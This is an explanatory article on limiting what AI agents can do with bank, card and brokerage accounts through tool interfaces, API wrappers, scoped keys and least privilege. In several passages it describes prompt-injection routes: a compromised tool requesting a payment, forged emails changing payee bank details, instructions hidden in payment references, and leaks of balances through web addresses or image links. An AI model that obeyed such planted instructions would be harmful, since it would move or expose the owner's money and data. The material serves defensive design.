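# Limiting what AI agents can do with financial accounts through tool interfaces and API wrappers

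## Agents, tools and the path from a request to an account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a named function, with defined inputs, that the agent can ask other software to run. One tool might return a bank balance, and another might send a wire. People connect agents to bank, brokerage, card and crypto accounts, and an agent can act on an account only through the tools and credentials people give it. Whoever builds the connection therefore decides in advance what the agent can do. They can supply tools that read the account and omit tools that move money. They can also get a key from the bank that does not work for transfers, which limits the damage from a mistake in the tools.

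An agent's tool interface is the complete set of tools it can call, with their names, descriptions and inputs. An API wrapper usually sits behind this interface. The wrapper is code that connects the agent to a provider's programming interface (API) and offers only some of the provider's operations.

A hypothetical small firm has $40,000 in an operating account, $120,000 in savings and one company card. It sets up an agent to reconcile invoices, which means matching each supplier's bill to the payment that left the bank. Some months later, it wants the same agent to pay the invoices that a manager has approved. The agent only had to look at the account to reconcile invoices, but it has to move money to pay them.

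### One question, five layers

Someone at the firm types, "What did we spend on software in March?" Five layers separate that question from the money: the model, the application that runs it, the wrapper, the bank's API and the account.

The model does less than people tend to assume. It takes in text and produces text, and it has no line to the bank. Along with the question it receives descriptions of the tools on offer. Applications can fetch these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications connect to servers that offer tools. In the specification from Model Context Protocol (2025), a tool definition includes a unique name, a description for human readers and a schema that sets out the expected inputs. A definition for the firm's agent, cut to the essentials, could look like this:

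```json
{
  "name": "list_transactions",
  "description": "Return posted transactions from the operating account and the card.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start_date": { "type": "string" },
      "end_date": { "type": "string" },
      "category": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["start_date", "end_date"]
  }
}
```

With the question and this definition in front of it, the model writes a call:

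```json
{
  "name": "list_transactions",
  "arguments": {
    "start_date": "2026-03-01",
    "end_date": "2026-03-31",
    "category": "software"
  }
}
```

That is the model's whole contribution so far, a name and three values. There is no account number in it and no password.

The application extracts the tool call from the model's output and passes it on. Under the Model Context Protocol, it sends the server a `tools/list` request to learn which tools exist and a `tools/call` request to invoke one. According to its documentation, the protocol does not govern how an application uses its model, so the developer decides whether a person sees the call before the application sends it.

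The call then goes to the wrapper, which in an MCP arrangement is the MCP server. If the wrapper has no tool with the name in the call, it returns an error and nothing reaches the bank. An early revision from Model Context Protocol (2024) lists unknown tools among its examples of protocol errors. If the tool exists, the wrapper builds a request in the form the bank expects and attaches the credential, which is the key, token or login session that makes the bank accept the request. Because the wrapper holds the credential, it doesn't have to appear in the model's text, where it could end up in the model's output and be exposed.

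A second credential, easily confused with the first, is often used one step earlier, between the application and the wrapper. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server vary its tool list according to the authorization sent with each request, so the firm's bookkeeper and finance director could get different tools from the same server. Their logins only give them access to the wrapper, and the bank checks the wrapper's own key.

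The bank's API checks that key and its scope, which is the set of operations and accounts the key can be used for. It then reads the account and returns the March transactions through the wrapper and the application to the model, which adds up the amounts and writes a sentence for the person who asked.

The bank receives a valid key and a well-formed request, but it cannot tell from them why the agent made the request. A bookkeeper may have wanted a total, or a sentence in somebody's PDF may have set the agent off. The wrapper can also offer less than its key allows. The firm's wrapper may contain a single function that lists transactions, while the key behind it would also authorize a wire for the full $40,000. In that case, only the wrapper's code limits the agent to listing transactions. This matters because some layers are much harder to get around than others.

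### Restriction, checks and the word "capability"

Capability restriction fixes in advance which operations an agent can call. If the firm's wrapper has no transfer function and its key cannot authorize a transfer, the agent cannot send money through it, whatever text the model produces.

A runtime permission check allows or refuses each call when the agent makes it, based on the call's inputs, its history or the current state. For example, a rule might allow payments under $500 and hold larger ones for a manager.

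The operations most worth restricting are value-moving ones, which can transfer, spend, trade, lend, borrow or pledge money or assets. Read-only access returns account data but offers no operation that changes the account.

Different groups use "capability" to mean different things. AI researchers mostly mean a model's skill, as when they test whether it can write working code. In "capability restriction", the word means an operation that is available to the agent. Restricting operations doesn't change the model's skill, so a model may be able to plan a convincing fraud but unable to transfer money because nobody gave it a transfer function.

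In computer security, "capability" has an older and stricter meaning. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it in its glossary as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Systems built on this idea give programs tickets for particular objects and keep no central list of who may access what. A bank's API key resembles such a ticket because the bank accepts it from whoever presents it, but many keys allow a whole range of operations, whereas a capability names one object.

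### What can go wrong with an unrestricted agent

The most ordinary risk is a simple mistake, such as misreading $1,150 as $11,500 or taking a reminder for a new bill. An agent with a payment function may then overpay the supplier or pay twice, and the firm has to try to recover the money. If the agent can only call `list_transactions`, the mistake leads to a wrong line in a reconciliation, which somebody can correct.

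An attacker can also exploit an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent reads. The agent may follow them as if its user had given them. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI travel agent whose user asks it to arrange five days in Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised, and the notes field of the response contains an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker's account. An agent with a payment function and loose policies could make that payment. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or the bank's key, only control over some text the agent reads during a legitimate task. Agents that reconcile invoices are exposed to this because they regularly read text from outsiders.

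The evidence that prompt injection happens often is weaker than the level of concern suggests. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a top-ten list of risks in language-model applications, and prompt injection ranked first in 2026 for the third year running. Yet according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledges in the list that injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incidents. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but it doesn't show how often injection happens. Regardless of frequency, OWASP advises developers in the same document to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to constrain what the model may do and what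 its outputs can reach.

Security engineers encountered a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so staff gave it a licence to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler had a valid licence, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

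The customer had no permission to write to that file but destroyed it through a program that did. This shows the difference between permission, which is what someone may do directly, and authority, which is everything they can bring about, including through others. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can lead into misusing access it holds for somebody else. Hardy concluded that the compiler went wrong because it "serves two masters". It drew some of its authority from the customer and some from the licence, and had no way to keep them apart.

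Each clause added to the rules to allow another legitimate case opened a security hole, and each restriction broke some legitimate program. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to declare which of two authorities it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which act as tickets to particular files. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in the directory, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could then not make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

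The firm's agent is a deputy in this position, because it has access to the bank on the firm's behalf while it reads documents that suppliers wrote. In one respect the problem is harder than it was with the compiler. Hardy could find the line of code where the compiler opened a file and have it state there whose authority it meant to use. A language model has no dependable place for such a statement, because the firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice both reach it as text, and, as Zhang and colleagues observe, text now drives what the agent does. If nobody can rely on the agent to distinguish the firm's instructions from the supplier's text, the obvious thing to adjust is how much access it has.

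### Least privilege and excessive agency

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper includes least privilege among its eight design principles. It requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Their first reason for the principle was to limit damage from accidents or errors, so it applies to an agent that misreads an invoice as much as to one that follows malicious instructions hidden in an invoice. Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object, and runtime permission checks derive from it.

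OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes what happens when builders of language-model applications ignore least privilege. It defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. It attributes this weakness to too many functions, too much permission and too much autonomy. Each cause has its own remedy, and banks have a counterpart to each remedy. In OWASP's example, a developer gives an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email then gets the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

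| Root | Remedy for the mail assistant | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | Use a plugin that can only read mail | Leave the transfer function out of the wrapper |
| Excessive permissions | Log in to the mail service with a read-only scope | Get a bank key that returns data and authorizes nothing else |
| Excessive autonomy | Have the user review each draft and press "send" | Have a manager confirm each payment |

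The first two rows are capability restriction. The third is a check on a particular action, which can only apply if the function exists. OWASP also mentions limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time, but classes them as measures that reduce damage without preventing it.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in the 2025 list to third in 2026, and incident data seems to support the experts' judgment. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and incident data agree most clearly. He supports the project and has an interest in the subject, so his word should not settle the matter. Still, the contrast with prompt injection is striking, because incident databases may contain few clear cases of injection but many cases of agents that could do more than their task required.

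Zhang and colleagues endorse least privilege but expect little from fixed limits. They list access restriction and tool filtering among the defences that earlier studies found to offer limited protection. They argue that static, hand-written access policies soon become inadequate as an agent's plans change, and cannot withstand an adversary who adapts. They propose giving each task a temporary agent with only the data it needs, and adjusting the data-sharing policy as results come in.

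This objection has little force for the firm's first job. Reconciling invoices needs the same few reading functions every month, and even an attacker who adapts cannot make a payment through a wrapper and a key that don't allow payments, though he may still obtain information, which is a separate concern. The objection is stronger for the second job, paying approved invoices, because the agent then needs a payment function, and a forged invoice can exploit the same function the firm uses for honest ones. Least privilege still limits how much money is at risk. A key that the bank accepts only for the operating account gives the agent access to $40,000, while one that also covers savings gives it access to $160,000, even though paying suppliers doesn't require the savings account.

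## Listing what the account allows and what the task needs

To apply least privilege, the firm has to know what its account allows and what each job needs. The bank's documentation covers the first, and the people who do the job today can explain the second.

The inventory should begin with what the account and the credential allow, regardless of which tools already exist, because the next version of the wrapper could offer anything the key allows. The bank's API reference is the obvious place to start. For example, the index on *Get account by id*, a reference page from the American business-banking company Mercury, lists operations from reading transactions and statements to adding a payee, editing a payee's details and changing the data attached to a transaction.

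Names in such an index can mislead. An endpoint list from Mercury includes the address `/account/:id/transactions` twice. GET, the web's method for fetching data, returns the account's transactions, while POST, the method for submitting data, creates a transaction, which means it sends money.

The index can also leave out actions the account allows. Mercury's index has operations for reading the list of users but none for adding a user, which customers presumably do on the website. If an agent works through a logged-in browser session, the inventory of what it can do has to cover the website too.

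### Twenty operations, sorted by effect

Account operations fall into five groups. Some only read the account. Others change labels and notes, such as the category of a transaction, without moving money. Preparatory changes also move no money, but they make a later payment possible or larger, such as adding a payee, linking an outside account or raising a limit. A fourth group moves money, and a fifth controls the account itself through passwords, contact details, API keys and user roles. This last group is small and easy to overlook. According to *Introduction to the Business API* by Revolut, a British financial company, roles and permissions determine who can view, move or manage money. An agent that can change roles or create keys could therefore undo every other decision in the inventory.

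For the firm with the operating account, the savings account and the card, the list could look like this:

| Operation | Group | Does reconciliation need it? | Does paying approved invoices add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read balances and statements | Reading | Yes | |
| List transactions | Reading | Yes | |
| List stored payees | Reading | No | Yes |
| Read the full card number | Reading | No | No |
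| Label a transaction or add a note | Labels and notes | Optional | |
| Add a payee | Preparatory | No | No |
| Change a payee's bank details | Preparatory | No | No |
| Link an outside account | Preparatory | No | No |
| Raise a payment or card limit | Preparatory | No | No |
| Draft a payment for a person to release | Preparatory | No | Yes, unless the agent sends payments itself |
| Send a payment to a stored payee | Value-moving | No | Yes, unless a person releases drafts |
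| Send money by link, with no stored payee | Value-moving | No | No |
| Move money between the firm's own accounts | Value-moving | No | No |
| Refund a customer | Value-moving | No | No |
| Set up a direct-debit mandate, which lets another party collect money | Value-moving | No | No |
| Trade currency or securities | Value-moving | No | No |
| Take a loan or draw on a credit line | Value-moving | No | No |
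| Buy something with the card | Value-moving | No | No |
| Change the password or contact details | Control | No | No |
| Create an API key or change a user's role | Control | No | No |

Reconciliation needs two of the twenty. Labelling is optional because the agent could report its matches to the bookkeeper instead. Paying approved invoices also needs the list of payees and one way of paying. Neither job needs the remaining fourteen.

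The test for each operation is whether the job would fail without it, and people will object to some of the resulting "No" entries. A paying agent doesn't need to add payees, for example, even though new suppliers turn up. A firm of this size may take on one or two a month, and the bookkeeper can enter each of them in a few minutes.

Other entries are listed because they are easy to forget. For example, Revolut lets businesses send money through payout links when they don't have the recipient's details. A firm that listed only "transfers" could easily miss this, and the agent could then use links to get around a rule that it may pay only stored payees.

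The table also shows that a provider's permission groupings can fit a job badly. Revolut's *Start building* describes four scopes for access tokens. The WRITE scope lets a program issue payment drafts, but also update counterparties (payees) and webhooks (addresses for automatic notices). If the firm chose drafts as the safer way to pay and asked for WRITE, its credential would also let the program change a supplier's bank details.

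*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines what a task needs more strictly, as the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request. Any action outside that set counts as privilege escalation. An action includes its inputs, so paying a supplier the $4,200 on an approved invoice is within the set, but paying the same supplier $42,000 is escalation. A list of operations cannot distinguish the two payments because the agent uses the same operation for both. Ji and colleagues concede that the minimal set is often unknown in advance. This is a serious difficulty for a general assistant that may get any request, but a much smaller one for a job the bookkeeper already does every month, because the firm can watch her do it and write down each operation she uses.

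### Permission and authority

The table records only the agent's permission. The firm should care just as much about the agent's authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) bases its analysis of access control on this distinction, adapted from earlier work by Bishop and Snyder.

In an example from Miller and Shapiro, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can read it without either of them breaking a rule. Bob lacks permission to read the file but has authority to read it through Alice. That authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to Bob, and her passing the text along.

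Suppose the agent is in Bob's position and the firm's bookkeeper is in Alice's. The firm keeps supplier invoices in a bookkeeping system, and the agent can correct the records there because scanned invoices often contain errors. A forged email tells the agent that a supplier has changed banks, so the agent replaces the account number on a $9,000 invoice. The manager checks the supplier's name and the amount and approves the invoice, and the bookkeeper pays it. The $9,000 goes to a thief, even though the agent has no transfer function and its bank key is read-only.

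The agent had authority to move that money because the bookkeeper could make payments, the agent could write to a record she trusted, and she used that record to make payments. Removing any one of these conditions removes the agent's authority. The firm can stop the agent from editing bank details, which is capability restriction applied to the bookkeeping system instead of the bank. Or the bookkeeper can phone the supplier on a known number whenever the details change.

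An agent can also cause a payment without using a payment operation. If it marks a paid invoice as unpaid, the bookkeeper may pay it again. If a program automatically pays every invoice labeled "approved", the agent can trigger a payment by changing a label. The firm should therefore note, next to each operation in the inventory, who or what acts on the result. It should also list the operations of any other system whose records lead to payments.

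Nobody can predict in general what a chain of people and programs will do, so Miller and Shapiro work with bounds. An analyst who looks only at who has access to what, and assumes every program is hostile, gets either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If the analyst also knows how some of the programs behave, a "maybe" can become a "no". The firm can use this method to check whether its agent can send a wire through the bank's API. If the agent has a read-only key, the access rights are enough to answer "no". If the key can send wires but sits behind a wrapper that only lists transactions, the answer from access rights alone is "maybe", and somebody has to read the wrapper's code to learn more. The route through the bookkeeper remains a "maybe" with either key until the firm knows how she handles changed bank details.

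Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they considered the difference enormous. They compared two commands that copy a file. `cp` receives the names of two files as text, so it must be able to open any file its user could name. `cat`, used with redirection, makes the same copy but receives the two files already open, so it could work with access to nothing else. The access a job needs thus depends partly on the tool's design, and the "Yes" entries in the firm's table could change with a different tool. A payment tool that accepts any account number as text needs much wider access than one that accepts only an approved invoice.

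### Losing money without a withdrawal

Trading is the easiest value-moving operation to mistake for a harmless one, because the money seems to stay in the account. If an agent can trade on an exchange but cannot withdraw, it can still spend $10,000 on 2,000 units of an asset at $5 each. If each unit is worth only $1, the holding is worth $2,000 and the account has lost $8,000 to whoever sold the units.

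This works with thinly traded assets, which have few waiting orders. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up to whatever the remaining sellers ask. In a busy market, the same purchase would barely move the price, and a thief could not count on being the seller.

Thieves used this method against customers of Binance, a large crypto exchange, in March 2018. According to Binance (2018), the thieves had collected customers' logins since early January, largely through imitation websites, created a trading API key for each account and then waited. In a two-minute period on 7 March, they used the keys to buy large amounts of a coin called Viacoin, while accounts they had prepared sold it at the peak price. The exchange's automatic risk system halted withdrawals, so the thieves could not take out the proceeds, and Binance froze their coins.

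Binance customers could lose money even though the thieves withdrew nothing. Binance announced that all funds were safe, but in the same statement it admitted that some customers' bitcoin had been used to buy Viacoin or other coins from sellers unconnected to the theft, and that it could not reverse those trades. Bloomberg reported both points in Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018). One customer told Motherboard, a technology news site, that forced purchases had cut a balance of 0.55 bitcoin to 0.04, a loss of roughly $5,000. This is only one person's claim, but it fits what Binance said.

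Users of 3Commas, a service that runs trading bots on customers' exchange accounts through API keys, suffered larger losses in 2022. In October, thieves with customers' keys traded a token called DMG on the exchange FTX. FTX's chief executive promised compensation but called it a "one-time thing", according to The Block's *FTX will compensate phishing victims up to $6 million, says Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). Unauthorized trades on Binance and other exchanges followed. 3Commas' *Update on investigation into API keys and attacks on exchanges* describes orders that drained balances through counter-trades, in which the thief takes the other side. The company speculated that the thieves had waited for a quiet market with many thinly traded pairs.

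In that update, 3Commas blamed phishing and malware, denied a leak from its own database and put the affected keys at less than 0.02% of almost a million. On 28 December, somebody published customers' keys online. SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) reports that the chief executive confirmed a set of 100,000 keys had come from the service. In its *Notice on API data disclosure incident*, 3Commas acknowledged that it had earlier pointed to phishing. The company asked the exchanges to revoke every key connected to the service.

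Unofficial estimates of the total vary. SiliconANGLE mentions a group of traders who lost about $22 million, while ForkLog, a crypto news site, cites a HAPI Labs investigation that estimated more than $27 million.

Neither company said in its statements whether the stolen keys also allowed withdrawals. Binance calls them trading keys, and 3Commas describes unauthorized trades. Thieves who could withdraw the money would have had little reason to trade against their victims instead, so most of these keys probably allowed trading but not withdrawals. Either way, disabling withdrawals on the keys would not have stopped the trades. People with stolen keys caused these losses without any AI agent, but an agent with a trading function could place the same orders if it followed an injected instruction or misread a price.

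### Rating each operation

The firm has limited time, so it has to decide which of the twenty operations on the list to examine most closely. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) provides a rubric for rating each tool's risk. Tools that only read, or whose effects stay within the agent's own working state, rate low. Tools that change the user's data reversibly, or can do only limited damage, rate medium. A tool rates high if its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or if it transfers value. Iyer and Babu use the rubric in a method that shows an agent a risky tool only once trusted authorization exists.

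Iyer and Babu had two people label a set of tools independently. The two disagreed on some, for instance on whether creating a draft is low or medium, and whether updating a calendar event should be high when the event could be a legal deadline. Every disagreement ended with the higher label. Applied to the firm's list, the rubric gives results like these:

| Operation | Can the firm reverse it? | Visible outside the account? | Transfers value? | Rating |
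|---|---|---|---|---|
| List transactions | Nothing to reverse | No | No | Low |
| Add a note to a transaction | Yes | No | No | Medium |
| Change a payee's bank details | Only until the next payment | No | Not by itself | Doubtful, so high |
| Move savings to the operating account | Yes | No | Only within the firm | Doubtful, so high |
| Buy a thinly traded asset | Rarely | Yes | Yes | High |
| Read the full card number | No | No | Not by itself | Low by the rubric, but should be high |

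The last row shows a weakness in the rubric. Reading a card number changes nothing, so it rates low, but anyone who has the card details may be able to spend with them. Revolut gives sensitive card details their own scope and accepts requests under that scope only from IP addresses the customer has listed. The firm should do the same, and rate any operation that returns a means of payment or a credential as though it moved money.

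Rounding up also does more harm here than in Iyer and Babu's method, where an unnecessarily high label only adds an authorization step. If the firm left out every operation that rated high, it would leave out sending payments, and an agent that is meant to send them could not do its second job. The firm should keep the operations the agent needs and use the ratings to decide how much scrutiny each one gets.

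Iyer and Babu acknowledge that they rate each tool separately, although a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others. Transfers between the firm's own accounts are an example. If the agent moves the $120,000 in savings to the operating account, the money still belongs to the firm. But if the agent can also make payments from the operating account, the transfer raises the amount it can send out of the firm from $40,000 to $160,000, even if the payment function cannot draw on savings.

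Splitting the operations between two agents doesn't necessarily help. Ji and colleagues describe an equivalent case on Android phones, where an app that can read Gmail credentials passes them to another that has internet access. Together they can send the credentials out, which neither could do alone. At the firm, one agent might maintain supplier records while another pays invoices. An attacker who gets the first agent to change a supplier's account number then only needs the second to pay that supplier's invoices as usual.

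So the firm should go through its list again, this time checking operations in pairs. For every payment operation that stays, it should look for operations that change where the money goes, how much is available or who has to approve the payment. Twenty operations make 190 pairs, which few people would check carefully. An agent that reads balances, lists transactions, lists payees, adds notes and sends payments has five operations and ten pairs. Most of the ten are harmless, but if the manager records her approval as a note, an agent that can write notes and send payments can approve its own payments.

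## Read-only access and what it leaves open

Agents that only need to view an account can work with read-only access, which is the strongest of the simple restrictions if the wrapper and the key both enforce it. Because the agent cannot make any payments, nobody has to decide which ones are acceptable or foresee what a forged invoice might contain.

Read-only access suits the firm's reconciliation job well. The agent produces a report and the bookkeeper reads it, so an error does no harm until somebody acts on it. Read-only access is enough for a job like this if somebody checks the report before acting on it and the data would be of little use to a thief, though bank data usually is useful to thieves.

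### Two consumer products and two banks

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI released a preview of Finances, a part of ChatGPT that connects to a person's financial accounts. It uses Plaid, a company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts. The preview was for Pro subscribers in the US, and OpenAI has since opened Finances to its other individual plans there, including the free one.

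According to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT cannot transfer money, pay bills, trade, open or close accounts, change account settings, or adjust retirement plan contributions. It also cannot file taxes or act as the user's financial, legal, tax or investment adviser. OpenAI can rule out the account operations by leaving out the tools for them. But leaving out tools does not stop a model from giving an opinion on whether to pay off a loan, so OpenAI can only disclaim the role of adviser.

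Anthropic followed with a beta called Personal Finance on 5 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it lets American subscribers to the Pro, Max and Ultra plans link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. It also uses Plaid. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* quotes Anthropic's promise that the feature "can't move, manage or invest your money". According to Mint's *Anthropic brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026), Claude receives the bank's name, the account's name and type, the last four digits of its number, balances, credit limits and up to 24 months of transactions.

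Claude seems to see less of a person's investments than ChatGPT does. Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank* cites Anthropic's help centre for the claim that investment accounts show balances but not holdings or trades. Era sells a competing connection, so it has a reason to point out gaps, but this one is easy to check. ChatGPT can show how a portfolio is divided and how each stock moved that day. Both products are read-only, so a customer can't tell from that label alone how much data each one reads.

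Banks can also build the connection themselves. Grasshopper Bank, an American digital bank, runs an MCP server through which customers can connect their accounts to Claude or ChatGPT. The bank calls the current version "strictly read-only" and says it cannot initiate transactions, move funds or change the account. The bank would handle any later write functions separately. First Internet Bank also has a connector, which requires customers to sign in again every seven days. The bank's instructions tell customers to choose "Allow always" when Claude asks for access. With a read-only connector, this choice cannot lead to an unwanted payment, but it removes the prompt that might have alerted customers to a lookup they didn't request.

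A product with a read-only connection to financial accounts can still have features that aren't read-only. In its May announcement, OpenAI described plans with Intuit, a maker of tax and accounting software, to let users go from a credit card recommendation to submitting an application inside ChatGPT. The application would leave the linked accounts untouched but could still give the user a new line of credit.

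Some institutions distinguish between reading an account and acting on it. The Paypers' *Anthropic links Claude to Plaid for finance guidance* reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks personal agents that can complete financial tasks on their own. Claude's read-only integration doesn't complete such tasks.

### The same line in European law

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, legally separates reading a customer's bank account from initiating payments from it. Outside companies can offer account information services, which collect data from the account, and payment initiation services, which submit payment orders to the bank at the customer's request. The United Kingdom wrote both categories into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU.

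Under the EU's payment services directive, a company that offers only account information has to register with a regulator, while one that initiates payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 in initial capital. The company identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate that states its role, so the bank can refuse a payment order from a company that may only read accounts. A customer who lets a budgeting app read an account has not agreed to let it make payments, and normally has to authenticate again for an online payment, with a code tied to the amount and payee. The directive also forbids account information services from using the data for anything except the service the customer asked for.

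The EU is replacing these rules with a new directive and a regulation, which the European Commission proposed in June 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The new rules still treat the two services separately. They have a transition period of more than a year, so PSD2 still governs both services in late 2026.

This legal split binds companies that offer such services to other people. If a firm creates a key at its own bank and gives it to its own agent, no regulator checks whether the agent only reads. The firm has to set that limit itself through its choice of key and wrapper.

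### How account data gets out

Read-only access protects the money in the account but leaves the information exposed. A stranger who obtains a firm's transaction list learns whom it pays, how much and on which day. If he sees that a cleaning company gets $4,200 near the end of every month, he can forge an email from that company that requests the usual amount at the usual time but gives a new account number.

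An agent needs a channel to pass the transaction list on, and email is the obvious one. Since July 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector has been able to draft and send email as well as search it, once administrators allow this. If a firm used that connector and a bank's read-only connector in the same assistant, an instruction hidden in an invoice could cause the assistant to email the list to a stranger, even if both connectors worked as their makers promised.

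An agent can also leak data by opening web pages, which is less obvious because it looks like reading. To fetch a page, software sends the page's address to a server, and that address can contain almost any text. Suppose a supplier's PDF contains an instruction to look up an exchange rate at an address that ends with the firm's current balances. If the agent fetches the page, whoever runs the site can read the balances in the server's log. Even without a browsing tool, data can leak the same way if the application automatically loads images in the model's replies and the model writes an image link with the balances in its address.

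Companies sell the combination because it is useful. EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis* describes Computer, a tool from the AI search company Perplexity that splits a task into parts and assigns them to agents. Computer can now read data from checking, savings, credit card and loan accounts through Plaid. An agent that can do more with the answer to a financial question also has more ways to leak the data behind it.

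For reconciliation, the firm can avoid most of this by giving the agent no email, web or messaging tools and having it write its report to a file that the bookkeeper opens. The bookkeeper then has to chase suppliers for missing invoices, because the agent cannot contact them.

The firm can also let the agent read less. Providers increasingly divide read access into parts, as Stripe's *Add financial insights to your agent* shows. Without registering for Stripe's service for outside accounts, a developer can have an agent request only the transactions in Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Balances, account details and transactions from outside banks require registration. The invoice agent needs transactions from one account and one card, but not the savings account's history.

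The company that runs the model also receives the data, whatever the agent does with it. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on conversations in its Personal Finance hub. Engadget points out that OpenAI applies the user's general ChatGPT settings, which allow training by default. After a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but whatever ChatGPT wrote about it stays in the conversation history until the user deletes those conversations.

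### Text that outsiders write into the account

An agent that can read only the firm's bank account still reads text written by strangers. Anyone who knows where to send the firm money can attach a reference to a payment, and that reference appears in the transaction list. It can be up to 140 characters long in a euro transfer, 80 in an American bank transfer, and 18 in a British Faster Payment. An attacker could send one cent with an instruction in the reference. Eighteen characters leave little room for one, but 140 are enough to tell an agent to open a web address and follow the instructions there.

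Merchant names are harder for an attacker to exploit. A business largely chooses the name that appears on its customers' card statements, but the name is usually limited to about two dozen characters, and the attacker would first have to get the firm to buy something from him.

The firm's wrapper shouldn't remove all payment references, because they often contain the invoice number and reconciliation depends on them. But reconciliation mainly concerns outgoing payments, and the firm itself wrote the references on those. The wrapper can therefore return outgoing payments in full and leave out incoming payments, or at least their references. The agent would then miss refunds from suppliers, which the bookkeeper can match by hand. This reduces how much text from outsiders reaches the agent, but merchant names and invoice text would still get through.

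If the agent has no payment function and no channel to the outside, an injected instruction can change only what the agent tells the bookkeeper. That can be enough for a thief, because the bookkeeper can make payments, and a report from the agent that a supplier has new bank details looks more trustworthy to her than an email from an unknown address.

### Wrong answers that people act on

The agent can also mislead the manager without being attacked. OpenAI warns that a spending breakdown may be wrong if it counts transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements or duplicate pending transactions as spending. Suppose the firm buys $3,100 of software on its card in March and pays the card bill from its operating account that month. An agent that adds up both accounts may report $6,200 in spending, and she may cancel a subscription the firm could easily afford.

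Old data causes a different error. In *How to let Claude see my Plaid bank data*, FinContext describes its own MCP server, which gives AI applications access to bank accounts through Plaid. The server reads Plaid's stored copy of the data, so transactions from the last hour or two may be missing. Its sync tool fetches the latest stored copy but doesn't request an update from the bank. If the bookkeeper pays a $9,000 invoice at ten o'clock and asks the agent at eleven which invoices are open, it may include the one she has just paid. She could then pay it again through her own access, which the agent's read-only limit doesn't cover.

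It is hard to say how often such errors happen. OpenAI tested its models on difficult personal finance tasks with help from more than 50 finance professionals. It reports a score of 79 out of 100 for the default model in Finances at launch and 82.5 for the more expensive one. The score combines experts' grades for quality with a measure of accuracy, so it isn't an error rate, and OpenAI designed the test itself. According to Mint, Anthropic advises users to review the transactions behind a calculation and confirm important figures with the bank.

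The wrapper can make that advice easier to follow. It can return the time of the last update with every answer, so the agent can report that its data ends at nine o'clock. It can also add up the transactions in ordinary code and return the total along with the entries behind it, so the model has less arithmetic to get wrong and the bookkeeper can check the total against the entries.

### When the data can pay

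Some account data is dangerous to disclose because it can be used to make payments. A full card number is a familiar example. In the United States, a bank account number and a routing number, the nine digits that identify the bank, are together almost enough to make a payment.

The reason is that in an American direct debit, the party collecting the money requests it. A utility company, for example, gives its own bank the customer's routing and account numbers, and that bank sends a request through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries these payments. The customer's bank normally takes the money from the account without seeing the customer's authorization, relying on the utility and its bank to have obtained one. A thief with both numbers can therefore enter them on the website of any business that accepts payment from a bank account and pay his own bills.

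The account holder can dispute such a debit, but the time allowed depends on the type of account. Federal rules generally give consumers 60 days from the bank statement that shows it. Those rules don't cover business accounts. Under the ACH network's rules, a bank usually has to return an unauthorized business debit by the second banking day after it settles, so the business might have one day to notice it. Monthly reconciliation would be far too late. A business in this position should therefore ask its bank to block direct debits or accept them only from companies it has named.

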